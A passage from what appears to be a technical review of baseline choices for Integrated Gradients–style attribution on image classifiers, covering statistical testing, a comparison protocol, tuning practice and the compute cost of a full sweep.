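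Tran and colleagues checked all 14 differences with paired $t$-tests, and every $p$-value was below 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, the threshold would be 0.0036, and nine of the differences would meet it. The differences for VGG19 and the transformer ViT-B/16 would not meet it on either measure.

Another of their comparisons has a much larger difference in budget. SmoothGrad with 8 noisy copies had an average deletion score of 0.080. Computing an IG map for every pairing of the 8 copies with 6 baselines lowered it to 0.024 with equal weights and 0.018 with the method's own weights. SmoothGrad needs 8 gradient evaluations, while the 48 IG maps would need 960 even with 20 steps each, the number used in the group's object-detection tests. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the larger budget.

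### A protocol for comparing baselines

A comparison that answers both the equal-budget and the equal-convergence question could go as follows:

1. Choose which model output to explain, how to combine the colour channels, and whether to rank pixels by signed or absolute scores. Use the same choices for every baseline.
2. Set some images aside for tuning. On these images, find the best blur width $\sigma_b$ and noise level $\sigma_n$ for each number of samples, because small noise needs more samples and the best setting may change with the budget.
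3. On the remaining images, compute maps for every baseline with 25, 50, 100 and so on up to 3,200 samples.
4. Score every map with several fills, including at least one that matches none of the baselines.
5. Repeat the random baselines with new draws.
6. Compare the baselines image by image with paired tests, and correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Plot each score against the number of samples, separately for each fill, and report the running time as well.

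The choice of output in step 1 can matter as much as the baseline. When Kim and colleagues used Spectral IG to explain the logit instead of the probability, its score fell in all nine of their test settings, by 0.129 on average. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, arguing that a map means little without the assumptions behind it. In a comparison of baselines, those assumptions include the sample count and the tuning procedure.

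Tuning on separate images keeps lucky errors during tuning from inflating the final score. Suppose ten blur widths are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-scoring width will look about 0.015 better than it is, which is as large as the gap between EG and Weighted IG on ResNet50. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on a subset of the images they used for the final test, and they caution readers about this. Their tuning didn't use the measure on which FRInGe did best, so that result is less suspect. Murphy and Shrestha chose a maximum width of 10 over 50 for Blur IG by looking at the measures they later reported. The effect is probably small with two options, but it wouldn't be in a sweep over dozens of settings.

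Repeating the experiment shows how much a score varies by chance. Kim and colleagues report results for a black baseline on ImageNet and ResNet-18 twice, and the scores differ by about 0.003 for each of IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG, perhaps because the images were different. The gap between IG and Spectral IG with a blurred baseline was only 0.010. Achara and colleagues put the training examples in a fixed pseudo-random order and took consecutive groups of 1,024, which is a simple way to get separate, reproducible draws for training-image baselines.

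Paired tests help because scores vary much more between images than between baselines. On ResNet50, Tran and colleagues' deletion scores had standard deviations across images of 0.068 for EG and 0.051 for Weighted IG, several times the 0.015 gap between the two means. Reducing the standard error of the difference to a third of that gap would take about 290 images per method if each method explained different images, but only about 40 if both explained the same images and their scores correlated at 0.9. Martino and Tschiatschek highlight every method whose 95% interval overlaps that of the best one. By that rule, insertion scores of 0.563 for Blur IG and 0.541 for a faster version of FRInGe count as close, although both methods explained the same images and a paired test might well separate them.

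### What a full sweep would cost

One long run gives the whole curve for the sweep in step 3. An EG map is a running average, so the software can save it at 25, 50, 100 samples and so on. For a single baseline with evenly spaced steps, each doubling can reuse all the earlier gradients. Each run therefore takes only 3,200 gradient evaluations, whichever baseline it uses. The table gives the totals for one image, with five independent runs for each random baseline.

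| Baseline | Settings | Runs | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and mean colour | 2 | 1 | 6,400 |
| Blurred copy, $\sigma_b$ = 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 5 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma_n$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 5 | 5 | 80,000 |
| Uniform noise | 1 | 5 | 16,000 |
| Training images | 1 | 5 | 16,000 |
| Total | 14 | | 134,400 |

For 1,000 test images, this comes to 134 million gradient evaluations per network, which would take one A100 about two and a half days at Myana and colleagues' speed of 1.6 milliseconds per evaluation. Six baselines with 500 samples each, as in the Distill tests, would need about 3 million evaluations. Tuning the blur width and noise level on another 200 images, with one run each, would add 6.4 million. The Gaussian runs should use paired draws, since 3,200 separate draws may be too few at low noise.

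Scoring the maps also takes forward passes. The design produces 336 maps per image, from 42 runs with 8 sample counts each. With 5 fills, an insertion and a deletion test for each fill, and 20 steps per test, scoring takes 67,200 forward passes per image. If a forward pass takes half as much computation as a gradient evaluation, scoring adds about a quarter to the computation needed to produce the maps. The whole sweep would still need far less computation than the training-set maps that ROAR requires for a single baseline.

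Even so, no published study appears to have run such a sweep. Myana and colleagues come closest in the number of baselines. They tested twelve on two networks, but only with their own method, one number of steps and one setting for each baseline. Kim and colleagues tested three baselines with three methods, always using 200 steps.

Myana and colleagues argue that their comparison of methods is still valid because all the methods share one baseline. Kim and colleagues found that Spectral IG beat Guided IG with a black baseline but not with the mean colour, which casts doubt on that argument.
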